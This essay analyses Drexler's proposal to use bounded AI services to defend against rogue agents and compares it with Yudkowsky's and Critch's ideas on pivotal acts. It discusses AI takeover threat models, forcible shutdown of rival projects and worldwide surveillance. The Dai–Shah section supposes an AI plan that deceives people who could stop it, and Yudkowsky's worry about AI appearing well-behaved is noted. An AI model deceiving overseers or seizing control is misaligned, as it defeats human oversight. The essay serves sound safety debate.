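# Using bounded superintelligent AI services to defend against rogue agents and stabilize the world

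## Drexler's proposal and the terms it uses

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence that Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published in 2019. In this model, great ability accumulates across a growing collection of AI systems, each doing a limited job for whoever requested it, rather than arriving as one artificial mind with its own aims. Drexler used the model to propose a way to protect against rogue agents, which are AI agents that act against the wishes of those responsible for them or that nobody controls. People could put the limited systems to work on defense before anyone builds a powerful autonomous agent, and a world prepared in this way might then coexist with such agents, including hostile ones, without falling under their control.

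The proposal answers a scenario that goes back to the 1960s. In 1966 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and pointed out that it could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom worked out the dangers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the scenario that grew out of this work, an AI agent improves itself until its abilities exceed those of human civilization, and people have to confront it with no comparable AI of their own. Drexler accepts that an intelligence explosion could happen, but doubts that such an agent would appear before people had comparable AI.

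*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), the full statement of the proposal, collects texts that Drexler circulated online between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in reply to discussions in the AI safety community. As a result, its forty sections overlap, and Drexler says he made only a modest effort to keep his terms consistent across them. The security proposal takes up about ten pages, in sections 29, 31 and 32. Most of the rest argues that services are the natural way for AI to develop.

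### Services and unified agents

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler often uses "service" to mean the task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. His favorite example is translation. A translation system takes in a string of characters, outputs another string, and then stops. It would translate a chemistry textbook better if it knew chemistry, and a novel better if it understood human motives, so there is good reason to give it far more knowledge than any human translator has. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) said that even then it would still be a mathematical function from text to text, and that he would not call it an agent.

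"Superintelligent-level" describes competence of this kind that far exceeds that of the best humans at the task in question. The phrase does not imply that a system has goals or that it learns. Drexler points out that we call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. He adds that AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, because a training process does the learning and the released system can be a fixed piece of software. This separation is a design choice, and it does not hold for systems that keep learning while people use them.

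A unified agent is a single AI system that pursues open-ended goals over a long time. Drexler's term is "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), by which he means a system that is opaque, able to do almost anything, able to modify itself, and likely to pursue goals in the wider world. Services can also plan and act. A self-driving car does both, and it passes the loose test for agents that Drexler gave in his talk, which asks whether a system is best thought of as directed toward goals, planning and interacting with the world. The car is still a service because its task ends when it has driven somebody to an address. Drexler's model allows for many agents like this, some of them highly capable.

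The bound matters because of Bostrom's argument that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones: staying in existence, keeping their goals intact, becoming smarter, improving their technology, and acquiring resources. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system whose whole goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing by acquiring a power station, and developers who optimize it for quality and cost will tend to remove any computation that doesn't serve the translation. He also relies on Bostrom's thesis that how intelligent a system is places almost no restriction on what it ultimately aims at, which would mean that very high intelligence can serve small goals.

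That reasoning is sound for systems whose goals are bounded, but it does not show that training will always produce such systems. Drexler is concerned that agent-like behavior could emerge unintentionally, for instance from interactions among services, and calls for further study of the problem.

### How a collection of services becomes general

Drexler takes general intelligence to mean an open-ended capacity to develop new abilities. In his account, a collection of narrow systems, such as translators and route planners, has general ability once it includes the service of developing new services. A person develops new abilities in their own mind, but in software one program can build an ability for another program to use.

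When a client wants a job done for which no service exists, development services work out with her what she wants, propose a design, build and train a system, test it, release it, monitor its performance and upgrade it. Each of these is a bounded task, and no system involved needs every ability or has to modify itself.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. If no tile covers a task, the task goes to a slower and more expensive layer of services that train a new system on demand. Tasks that those services can't handle go to a still broader layer, which does AI research. Drexler (2019) summarized the idea in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, at a workshop in Puerto Rico in January 2019, with the slogan that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI. The layers together can cover the space even though no single tile is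 large.

The same idea explains accelerating progress. If advances in AI let people automate human tasks one after another, they also let people automate the tasks of AI research, and the resulting tools speed up further advances. Drexler cites early cases from 2017, in which programs searched for better neural-network designs and training algorithms. He expects this feedback to run through the whole technology base rather than through one machine that rewrites itself.

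A full collection of services could do anything useful that a unified agent could do, which weakens the practical reasons for building the agent. But the services could also build one, and Drexler acknowledges that they would lower the barriers to AGI agents. He sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and because so many people want AGI, he thinks somebody will probably build it unless others actively prevent it. Services would also strengthen criminals and other bad actors. His model therefore still includes rogue agents, but they would appear in a world that already has comprehensive AI services.

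### Great ability without dominance

Section 29 of Drexler's report considers the moment when the first superintelligent agent appears. Discussions of AI risk had usually assumed that other AI would still be weak at that point. Drexler instead considers a world that already has, or readily could have, superintelligent-level advice and security services. Defenders could then hold arbitrarily large advantages in strategic analysis, intelligence gathering and equipment in place across a range of possible conflicts. They could gain these advantages without handing over command. Fast tactical responses might need to run at machine speed, but strategy unfolds more slowly, so advisory services could offer human leaders excellent options to choose from.

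Drexler also gives a moral reason. Some future AI systems might deserve to be treated as persons, and writers on AI risk have sometimes suggested that safety would require stunting such systems, enslaving them or never creating them. Drexler thinks that with strong enough security, such systems and humans could live together under effective law that restricts both very little.

In Drexler's account, whether an agent could seize power depends on what everyone else can do. In Section 31, he makes this more precise using Bostrom's term "cognitive superpower". Bostrom names six areas in which an AI system might have a superpower: intelligence amplification, economic production, technology development, strategic planning, software hacking and social manipulation. An agent has a superpower in one of them only if its ability there substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global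 civilization, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler proposes the word "supercapability" for ability that is merely enormous by present standards. For example, an agent that can find a flaw in almost any program has the hacking superpower if nobody else can do that. It would be just as skilled, but would not have the superpower, if defenders' services had found and repaired the same flaws a year earlier.

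This conceptual distinction cannot settle which situation will arise. Drexler grants that automated AI research could open a large gap between the leading developer and the next, and that strong asymmetries could then give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. That actor might be a government or a company that has the best services, with no rogue agent involved. An agent without any superpower might also do terrible damage if the damage is easy to inflict and hard to prevent. That depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to prevent it.

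### The four claims and the four steps

Section 32 turns these ideas into a proposal, under the title "Unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability". An unaligned agent is one that does not share human values. Drexler makes four claims:

1. Powerful superintelligent-level capabilities can come before AGI agents.
2. People could apply those capabilities to strengthen defensive stability.
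3. Unopposed preparation makes strong defensive capabilities possible.
4. Strong defensive capabilities can constrain problematic agents.

Much hangs on "unopposed" in the third claim. Defenders would do their work while no hostile agent of comparable ability yet existed to hinder them. Drexler expects them to have vast means for it, "literally astronomical" in the limit, because he thinks that civilizations as a whole will seek security and resources much as Bostrom's agents would. He then gives four steps for using the head start:

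1. a design competition between red teams and blue teams, at superintelligent level, before any threat appears;
2. early deployment of well-resourced security services;
3. continuing surveillance, directed at physical capabilities;
4. continuing security measures, likewise physical.

In the competition, red teams devise attacks and blue teams devise defenses, and the aim is to learn what it would take to block every attack with an ample margin. Drexler suggests giving attackers in the simulations the benefit of the doubt about the kinds of things they can do, while giving defenders very large quantitative advantages. A thorough search would need something close to what Bostrom calls technological completion, at least on paper. The teams would need designs for nearly every technology that physics allows, because a blue team would be unprepared for any kind of weapon that the red team overlooked.

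Deployment then puts the winning defenses in place, with more equipment and computing power than the exercises called for. Surveillance is used only to establish a reliable upper bound on the physical threat an untrustworthy actor could pose, whatever its intentions. If that bound stays below what the defenses can handle, nobody needs to act. The fourth step covers cases where action is needed. Crude measures might require forceful intervention or tight restrictions on what actors may own, and Drexler hopes that better designs would allow milder measures.

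The proposal does not require anyone to have solved the problem of giving an AGI agent the right values, since the defenders use services and people set the policy. It also avoids letting one well-intentioned AI run the world, which Drexler thinks would provoke opposition from powerful actors. His one example of existing technology is seL4, an operating system whose security rests on mathematical proof. He calls such guarantees unhackable, which is too strong, because a proof covers only the specified properties and depends on assumptions about the hardware.

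### Defense that does not threaten

Drexler wants services that are impartial and "genuinely defensive", able to protect everyone's physical safety but of no use for conquest. This requirement is meant to avoid the security dilemma in international politics, in which one state's protective measures look threatening to others, who then arm in response, and everybody may end up less safe. Drexler observes that present-day security depends heavily on measures that both protect and threaten. Deterrence, for example, keeps the peace with offensive weapons. If states used superintelligent-level services to build more of these, the arms race would speed up.

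In Section 32, Drexler sets aside the questions of how people would perceive such a system, what they would want from it and which steps would lead to it. Two of his own steps, physical surveillance and limits on physical resources, make these hard questions harder, because a government that must accept them will ask who runs the system and whether the owner could turn it to other uses. Drexler began to answer in his 2018 talk. He said security systems could be benign as well as effective if people prepared them in time and many actors had aligned goals. He thought an enormous expansion of production could give those actors a common interest, because there would be enough for nearly everyone, from billionaires and the Chinese government to the rural poor in Africa, to prefer the new order to the old. He left open how to make surveillance tolerable, and he has taken up related questions in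 his writing since 2024.

### What the proposal takes for granted

Drexler words his claims cautiously. He writes that services "can" precede agents, or that they "will (or readily could)" do so, and that unaligned agents "need not" threaten stability. He calls the four points an abstract sketch, not a map of the road or the destination. The slides for the Puerto Rico workshop describe the whole model as mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive, so it is in part advice about how to build AI. He is bolder only in the afterword to the report, where he expects services to come before advanced agents and calls this a robust conclusion. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that the abstract model fitted the AI of the day quite well, even though large language models, systems trained on huge amounts of text, were far from anything he had anticipated. This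 assessment of his own work concerns how AI develops and does not support the claim that defenses would hold.

The security proposal depends on three assumptions. One is that there will be enough time to design, test and deploy a worldwide defense, which could take years. The preparation period is the time between gaining strong AI services and facing a rogue agent of comparable strength. Having the services first doesn't guarantee that this period will be long enough. An obvious objection is that somebody will assemble an agent out of services as soon as the services allow it, leaving no preparation period.

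The proposal also depends on defense being able to beat attack. Drexler assumes the blue team has as large an advantage in resources as it needs, but real defenders have limited budgets, and in some fields a small attacker may be able to do more harm than a much richer defender can prevent.

The last assumption is that enough states and companies cooperate. Preparation is no longer unopposed if rival governments fear it and work against it, and a defense that leaves out a major AI developer does not cover that developer. Drexler asks whether powerful, risk-averse actors might see their interests as aligned closely enough to cooperate, and leaves the question open.

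No AI system is yet as capable across tasks as the proposal assumes. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on all three assumptions therefore comes from weaker systems, and it could mislead in either direction because stronger AI will help both attackers and defenders.

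## Choosing a goal: lasting defense or one decisive act

Drexler's four steps aim at a lasting condition in which defenders stay ahead of any agent that might try to take over. Other people who worry about rogue agents have aimed at a single event, in which the first group to build a powerful and safe AI uses it once, drastically, so that nobody can build a dangerous one afterwards. The choice between these goals comes before the technical work because it affects what kind of AI the defenders need, whom they must persuade and how much time they need.

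### What counts as a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls such an event a pivotal act. His entry *Pivotal act* on the online reference site Arbital defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, this means settling the outcome of AI development in humanity's favor, or at least making a good outcome far more likely.

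Yudkowsky deliberately kept the definition of "pivotal act" narrow, because almost any project could be said to affect AI risk indirectly. Someone studying unemployment among truck drivers, for example, could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. The online post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* says that the term began to spread around 2020 and that most people picked it up from context without reading the entry that defined it.

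To show which acts count as pivotal, Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace ends the game well and a black ace ends it in ruin. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that changes them from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal, because the game goes on much as before.

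A pivotal act doesn't have to involve force. In one of his examples, a restricted AI builds machines that scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could do a century of AI safety research in under four days. They might still fail, but they would no longer be short of time.

Yudkowsky also answers an argument that resembles Drexler's, that companies will build voice assistants rather than general AI because that is what customers want. He replies that assistants don't stop anyone from building general AI later. The same is true of AI services, as Drexler grants, so they affect the outcome only if people use them to build defenses that work.

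### Why a weak AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that any AI able to perform a pivotal act must itself be dangerous. He starts from competition among developers, noting that the graphics processors (GPUs) AI largely runs on are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back, they would gain time, but weaker ones would eventually be able to build one too unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

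Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer cannot prevent catastrophe just by building a harmless AI, because a less careful company could still destroy the world six months later. While only one or a few groups have AGI, they have to use it to stop others from doing so. His usual example of such a "pivotal act" is to "burn all GPUs" with tiny machines that seek out and destroy the chips. He says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power needed because every realistic pivotal act he knows of is politically unmentionable.

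He then rules out a "pivotal weak act", one that an AI could perform while being too weak to be dangerous. If people could stop the other developers with the abilities they already have, they could do it now without waiting for AI. They can't, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. The AI must therefore be able to do things that people could not work out, which makes it too capable for weakness alone to keep it safe.

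Practice doesn't solve the problem either. Developers can train a system on millions of attempts at a cheap, safe task, but they can't let it fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. Its good behavior would have to carry over from safe training to a situation it had never encountered.

Drexler's proposal departs from this argument. Yudkowsky assumes that a system with superhuman problem-solving ability is dangerous unless it is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its makers intended. He supports this by observing that skills generalize, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Drexler can accept this observation, since his services are supposed to be safe because they work on bounded tasks and then stop, even if they know a great deal about dangerous things. It is harder to say whether bounded tasks can add up to defending the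 world.

Yudkowsky also assumes that the other developers will resist. If most of them helped, the AI would face much less opposition and could be weaker. He had some evidence for this in 2022, when the leaders of some large developers openly disdained talk of AI safety. But the assumption depends on particular people at a particular time, unlike his claims about what intelligence can do.

### The harm of planning the act

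In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) objects to what happens once a group plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. The group might hack competitors and destroy their data, wreck their hardware with small robots, flood the media with campaigns against them, or threaten them. To do any of this, it has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world.

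Critch expects other institutions to stop cooperating with such a group, and its own staff to trust one another less as it grows. Once it had a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could interfere. Competitors would probably have heard of the plan by then, for instance from former members. Fearing for their property and perhaps their lives, they would take more risks to get to AGI first. On this view, the plan could make the world more dangerous for years even if nobody carried it out.

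Critch also agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he argues that this doesn't mean the first group to succeed must destroy everyone else's hardware. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. Critch does want humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example with devices that disable electronics using an electromagnetic pulse, but he thinks AI developers are the wrong people to plan and build them.

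A critic commenting on Critch's essay pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Demonstrations of frightening results had not led the world to ban it, even though everybody understands what a plague is and no giant industry is pushing for the research. The critic also thought that a single group was much more likely to manage a decisive act than all the major governments together. Critch answered that this ignored the years leading up to the act, when the plan would frighten other laboratories and institutions. The critic still thought the single group's chance of success was several orders of magnitude higher, even after allowing for the reactions of others. Neither of them offered a calculation, so the size of the advantage is a guess. But the comparison with pathogens does count against any plan that relies on evidence alone to bring governments together.

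Two months later, Critch (2022) set out his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He keeps the aim of changing humanity's course but separates the outcome from the way people reach it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue agents. If one institution imposed this on everyone, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies separately carried out steps such as designing the emitters and installing them in their own territories, it would be what he calls a pivotal process. He thinks this would be safer because the parts could be installed one at a time, and easier because it would cause less alarm. He does not predict that it will succeed.

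Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the same essay that the immune system sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as an example to be frank about how scary these things are. He identified a real weakness in the proposal, because spreading the work among many parties settles who acts but does not remove the coercion if even one capable country stays out. Another commenter noted that such pulse devices probably still rely on chemical explosives, so using one against a computer in China or Russia would amount to firing a missile into that country.

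### Three difficulties with one AI in control

Some writers on AI safety have imagined a much larger change, in which a single extremely powerful agent takes control of the world and optimizes the future according to human values. Drexler discusses this in section 32.7 of his report, in one short paragraph, and gives three difficulties:

- It seems impossible to define human values in a way that people would generally accept.
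- It seems impossible to build a system that people would trust to optimize the world.
- It would be difficult to take control of the world, openly or by stealth, without provoking powerful actors to prevent it by striking first.

He concludes that the basic problem is physical security, and that defenders can address it without running into any of these difficulties.

A limited act such as disabling chips avoids the difficulty about values because it requires no theory of the good life. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that performed such a pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Outsiders would still have trouble trusting the system, because they would have no chance to inspect it before it acted, and an inspection would reveal the plan.

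Pre-emption is the most serious of the three for both kinds of plan, and it arises from the same fear that Critch describes. A government that learned that a company meant to disable its computers would have every reason to seize or destroy the company's equipment. It could not protect itself this way if the leading group were so far ahead that nobody noticed in time. In section 33 of his report, Drexler gives a reason to doubt that anyone will be that far ahead, which is that he expects many groups to develop AI together, so that the world's combined AI capacity greatly exceeds that of any single system. But this does not rule out a wide lead for one developer, which he elsewhere admits is possible.

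Concentration also has a drawback if the act succeeds. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a single aligned optimizer is a single point of failure, because nothing else in the system can correct it if its values are slightly wrong or conditions change from those in its training. The paper supports this by analogy with the internet, immune systems and ecological networks, which survive the loss of parts. It also concedes that systems with many actors suffer coordination failures that a single optimizer would avoid, and that decentralization alone guarantees nothing. It proposes designing institutions for systems with many actors, as people have done with regulation.

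### Comparing the two goals

The table compares a decisive act by a single group with the kind of defense that Drexler and Critch have in mind.

| | One decisive act | Lasting defense |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | One group with a lead over all others | Many states and companies |
| Agency | High, if machines must operate alone in unfamiliar places | Lower, if bounded services are enough and people set the policy |
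| Consent | Little beforehand, since a warning invites resistance | A great deal, since states must accept surveillance and limits on equipment |
| Reversibility | Low once the act begins | Higher, since people can change one part at a time |
| Speed | Perhaps months, before rivals catch up | Probably years |
| Upkeep | None if the act settles matters for good | Permanent |

The entry for the act's upkeep is too generous, because an act that depends on permanently suppressing chip-making needs upkeep just as a defense does, and has far less consent. Under Critch's essay, a commenter asked what the successful group is supposed to do after it melts the world's GPUs. The commenter argued that every government would treat the group as an enemy and attack it, and that countries would then rebuild their chip factories and become more hostile. To prevent this, the AI would have to be able to defeat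 all the world's armed forces, and the group would have to become a government or control the existing ones. The critic who had defended unilateral action agreed that melting the chips would not be pivotal unless something also stopped people from making new ones. His suggestions, machines that keep destroying chips and are extremely hard to eradicate or propaganda that keeps governments from turning hostile, are both continuing operations.

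Reversibility also doesn't clearly favor a lasting defense over one decisive act. Mistakes can be corrected while a defense is being built, but an organization that monitors physical capabilities everywhere may be hard to dismantle once it exists. The brain-scanning example, by contrast, would leave every government in place.

### A pivotal act carried out slowly

Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require the act to be quick, violent or the work of one group. Achieving the "ample margin of safety" that Drexler wants would enormously raise the chance of a good outcome, so it would pass Yudkowsky's test. In Critch's terms, it would be a pivotal outcome. A finished defense is therefore one way of changing the game, and its supporters have to meet the same standard as the supporters of a decisive act. A defense that protected most countries but left one developer free to build an unbounded superintelligence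 might resemble the card that moves the odds from 50% to 51%.

One argument against holding defense to this standard comes from a commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. The commenter wrote that the term "pivotal act" draws an artificial line through the range of possible actions and tempts people to look for heroic ones, although people usually make complex systems safer through many modest improvements. This is persuasive if failures range from small to large, so that people can learn from the small ones.

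Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about whether small failures will give enough warning of large ones. In section 35 of his report, Drexler writes that small successes and failures usually come before large ones. Small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did, and researchers ran low-power nuclear chain reactions before anyone set off a nuclear explosion. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only at high levels of intelligence, such as an AI's ability to deceive its makers by looking well-behaved, and he thinks the first sufficiently serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it. If Drexler is right, builders can improve a defense in stages, and even a partial defense has considerable value. If Yudkowsky is right, a partial defense may work well until it meets an agent that defeats it completely.

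Security services with enough margin of safety to outmatch every possible attacker would also outmatch every government, and whoever commanded them might be able to impose their will on everyone else. Much therefore depends on Drexler's requirement that the services be useless for conquest. If engineers cannot meet it, building the defense would give its owners the same dominance that a decisive act gives the group that performs it, only later and with more warning. Rivals who expected this would have a motive to act first, as Drexler describes in section 32.7.

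The two goals differ mainly in how they are reached. Many parties can watch a lasting defense being built, object to it, and change parts of it before it is complete. A decisive act requires one group to make an enormous decision on behalf of everyone, and that group's AI has to work the first time.

### The case for each goal, and what its advocates want now

The best argument for a decisive act is that building a lasting defense will be too slow. A worldwide defense takes years, and in fields where an attack takes few resources, a single developer outside the agreement can make it fail. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that coordinating on AI is structurally harder than controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Laboratories, companies, universities, states and open-source communities all develop AI independently, and none of them can coordinate the rest. But this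 also makes a decisive act harder to complete, because the group performing it would have to reach all of these developers and keep them under control.

The best argument for lasting defense is that it doesn't require anyone to be right on the first attempt or to trust a single group with the world. Evidence from present-day governance gives this argument modest support. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that no single country or actor can easily cover the full chain from identifying risks to responding to incidents, so states and companies need to share evidence and responsibility. But this finding is about people working with the AI of 2026. A government with superintelligent-level services might be able to cover the whole chain alone, which would remove a practical reason for cooperating.

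Critch came to think that stopping rogue agents would be only part of the job. In a later essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he put the chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result at about 35%. He added a further 50% for a slower process in which people hand over more and more of the economy to AI until industry can run without them, and they die from pollution, exhausted resources or war. These figures, which total about 85% by 2050, are his own judgment. By these estimates, even a perfect defense against rogue agents would leave the larger danger in place, because people would be giving up control willingly. He therefore wants to strengthen industries that exist to care for people, such as health care, so that humans keep some economic power.

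Yudkowsky's position has also become harder to place on either side. On April 1, 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin*, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but in it he called it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call for delaying artificial superintelligence worldwide until alignment is guaranteed, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, calls this an extreme proposal that would effectively outlaw promising AI progress.

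A worldwide delay needs no AI to carry it out, so Yudkowsky's own argument that a safe AI would be too weak does not apply to it. Like Critch's pivotal process, it needs many governments to take part. It also resembles the option that Yudkowsky said in 2022 would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. The demand for a guarantee makes the delay open-ended, and states would have to enforce it throughout.

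People disagree about whether to rely on a delay alone. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* records an exchange in which one side argues that the philosopher William MacAskill, who favors a wider range of measures, is staking humanity's future on a single approach. MacAskill's side responds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closer to doing that. It adds that someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone has reason to stake everything on a moratorium. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could also believe that only a moratorium would reduce it, but the respondent knew of nobody who held that view. At moderate levels of risk, the argument for working on defenses as well becomes much stronger.

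Delay and defense can also support each other. In July 2026 the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay that long could give a defense many of the years it needs, provided it held back dangerous agents but not the services that defenders would use to prepare.

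## Estimating how much time there is to prepare

Drexler's security proposal relies on defenders having time to prepare even without a deliberate worldwide delay, because he expects AI services to reach superintelligent level before anyone builds a unified agent of that ability. How much time defenders have depends on whether services do come first, and on how soon afterwards somebody uses them to build an agent.

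### Why services might come first

In the usual story about runaway AI, an agent learns to write better AI software before it understands the world well enough to seize control of it. Drexler points out that the skill of writing better AI software would therefore exist before the danger did. The developers would also have worked with weaker versions of this skill for some time. They could use it in their own research, and they would have little reason to build it into an opaque system that rewrites itself, because engineers get better results from parts they can test, exchange and combine.

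He doesn't think safety would slow them down much. Research that only produces better algorithms has no direct effect on the world, so it needs little human intervention. People would concentrate on supervising the applications, where they have to explain what they want anyway.

Drexler also thinks some people would build a unified agent out of curiosity or because they have long dreamed of it, but he considers military competition, economic competition and the wish for better lives to be stronger forces. These create demand for particular results, such as a spacecraft design or a patient's recovery, and no single result requires every ability. A unified agent would have to combine all the abilities in one system, together with the means of acquiring new ones, and Drexler notes that this is widely thought to need conceptual breakthroughs. Services, however, can grow out of ordinary engineering.

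In section 30 of his report, he considers a less favorable case, in which the best AI-building system is opaque and untrustworthy. Its developers could return to a saved earlier version and repeat the work with changes. They could have many systems compete to write the shortest program that can still learn a wide range of skills. Such a program would have no room for knowledge of geography, history or people, and the developers could then train safe services from it. This proposal is untested, and it depends on developers recognizing the danger and choosing this longer route while their competitors carry on.

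### Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised the main objection in 2019 in an online discussion with Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, who had written a summary of Drexler's report. Dai did not understand where the period of "unopposed preparation" came from. Even if services came first, somebody might connect them into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they were good enough. Agents would then arrive at almost the same time as services. Dai also thought many people would have a strong reason to build an agent quickly, because it might let them take over the world before the defenders were ready.

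Shah suggested that Drexler would deny that such a takeover was possible, because an agent would not be much more capable than all the services around it. Dai replied that the proposal would then need no special defenses, since police and armies equipped with services could deal with agents as they would deal with human criminals who had services. Because Drexler plans an enormous effort in advance, Dai argued, he must think that agents are a special threat that will arrive later. The only reason for a delay that Dai could find in the report was the remark about conceptual breakthroughs.

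Shah's own reason was that the training methods of the time produced systems that optimized over a limited period, and it was unclear how to get one that planned over the very long term. He found only one exception plausible, a system that learned by trial and error in a very complex environment where only long-term planning brought success. He argued that connecting bounded services would not create long-term goals. For example, a plan maker could think for an hour and hand over a plan, and a plan executor could carry out the next step of whatever plan it received. Together they could handle long tasks, although neither would have a long-term goal.

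Dai asked why this combination would be safe. A plan for curing cancer might include deceiving the people who could stop it, or even causing human extinction. Someone who read the plan could reject it, but a developer in a hurry might remove human review and train the planner to write plans for machines. Shah conceded he had said the wrong thing. The dangerous intermediate goals would still exist, but in the plan rather than in the planner. He felt this was easier to deal with but couldn't really say why. He agreed that the question was an important crux, and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough that everyone should accept them.

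Shah also listed the sections of the report that might support a delay. Dai found that most of them argue only that agents will not come before services, which would still be true if agents came a week later.

The report supports Dai's point. Section 32.4, which should support the claim about unopposed preparation, describes the vast resources that defenders could use if they had time, but gives no reason to think they would have it. Drexler also concedes that services could build agents on request unless somebody imposes constraints (section 29.4), and that AI research capacity will probably be widespread (section 33). Many people would therefore have access to services that can build agents, and preparation would stay unopposed only if all of them chose not to build such agents or something stopped them.

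Drexler's best reply, also in section 33, is that if capability is spread widely, a new agent is one strong system among many comparable ones. Shah had guessed this answer. But it makes defense much harder, because defenders would face attackers nearly as well equipped as themselves, without the huge advantages that they build up in advance in section 32.

### Whether tools turn into agents

Dai's objection requires only one person who wants an agent. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that markets would push nearly everyone toward agents. A tool gives people answers and leaves them to act, while an agent acts without waiting for people. An agent can also decide which data to learn from, which calculations are worth doing and how to improve its own design. Branwen expected companies that relied on a person to act on the AI's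 answers to lose to competitors that used agents. Shah answered that separate services could improve one another, so a collection of them would also benefit from ever-improving AI, but he still expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

He based this on the history of deep learning, in which developers had repeatedly found that training one system "end to end", on a whole task at once, worked better than joining separately designed parts. Shah later said that, at any given time, structured collections of parts handle the most complex tasks. In his account, single systems take over those tasks as data, computing power and model size grow, and the collections move on to harder ones. Drexler had replied to him by email that broad ability consists of many tasks connected in a network, which no single end-to-end training process covers. He added that any mechanism that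 let an agent combine its abilities would presumably let engineers combine services as well.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, took a middle position. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he accepted that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs significantly before a single superhuman system existed, but he expected unified agents to overtake the services later. He thought more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with an agent. He also doubted that complex work divides neatly. For example, writing his comments required him to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how several services would share that job.

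Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy one AI proposes or the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep a chief executive. The narrow systems then merge into one that makes decisions, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo thought people should not rely on global coordination to prevent unbounded agents, because humans are generally bad at coordinating.

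In his 2023 look back at the report, Drexler came closer to his critics' view, writing that general agentic systems might be more directly accessible than he had thought and that their development seemed likely. One language model could now translate, write software and give advice. He judged that this significantly weakened, but did not refute, his argument that combining many abilities in a single system would add great complexity.

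In the same year, another reader of the report described how automation could arrive suddenly. If, to use invented figures, building a general model cost $999 billion and adapting it to each further job cost $1 billion, companies could automate almost nothing until the general model existed, and almost anything soon afterwards. This matters for the head start because a long series of narrow services would give defenders years of practice, while a single general model would provide the means of defense and the basis for an agent at the same time.

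Drexler still holds his main claim. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the turn of 2026, he writes that unified agents "may be developed", but that current AI is a pool of diverse models that people combine into systems. He regards "agentic" products as workflows that organize task-focused behavior, without goals of their own. In January 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, introduced Drexler's thinking to readers of his newsletter, describing it as a shift from singular systems to an ecology (Clark 2026, *Import AI 441*).

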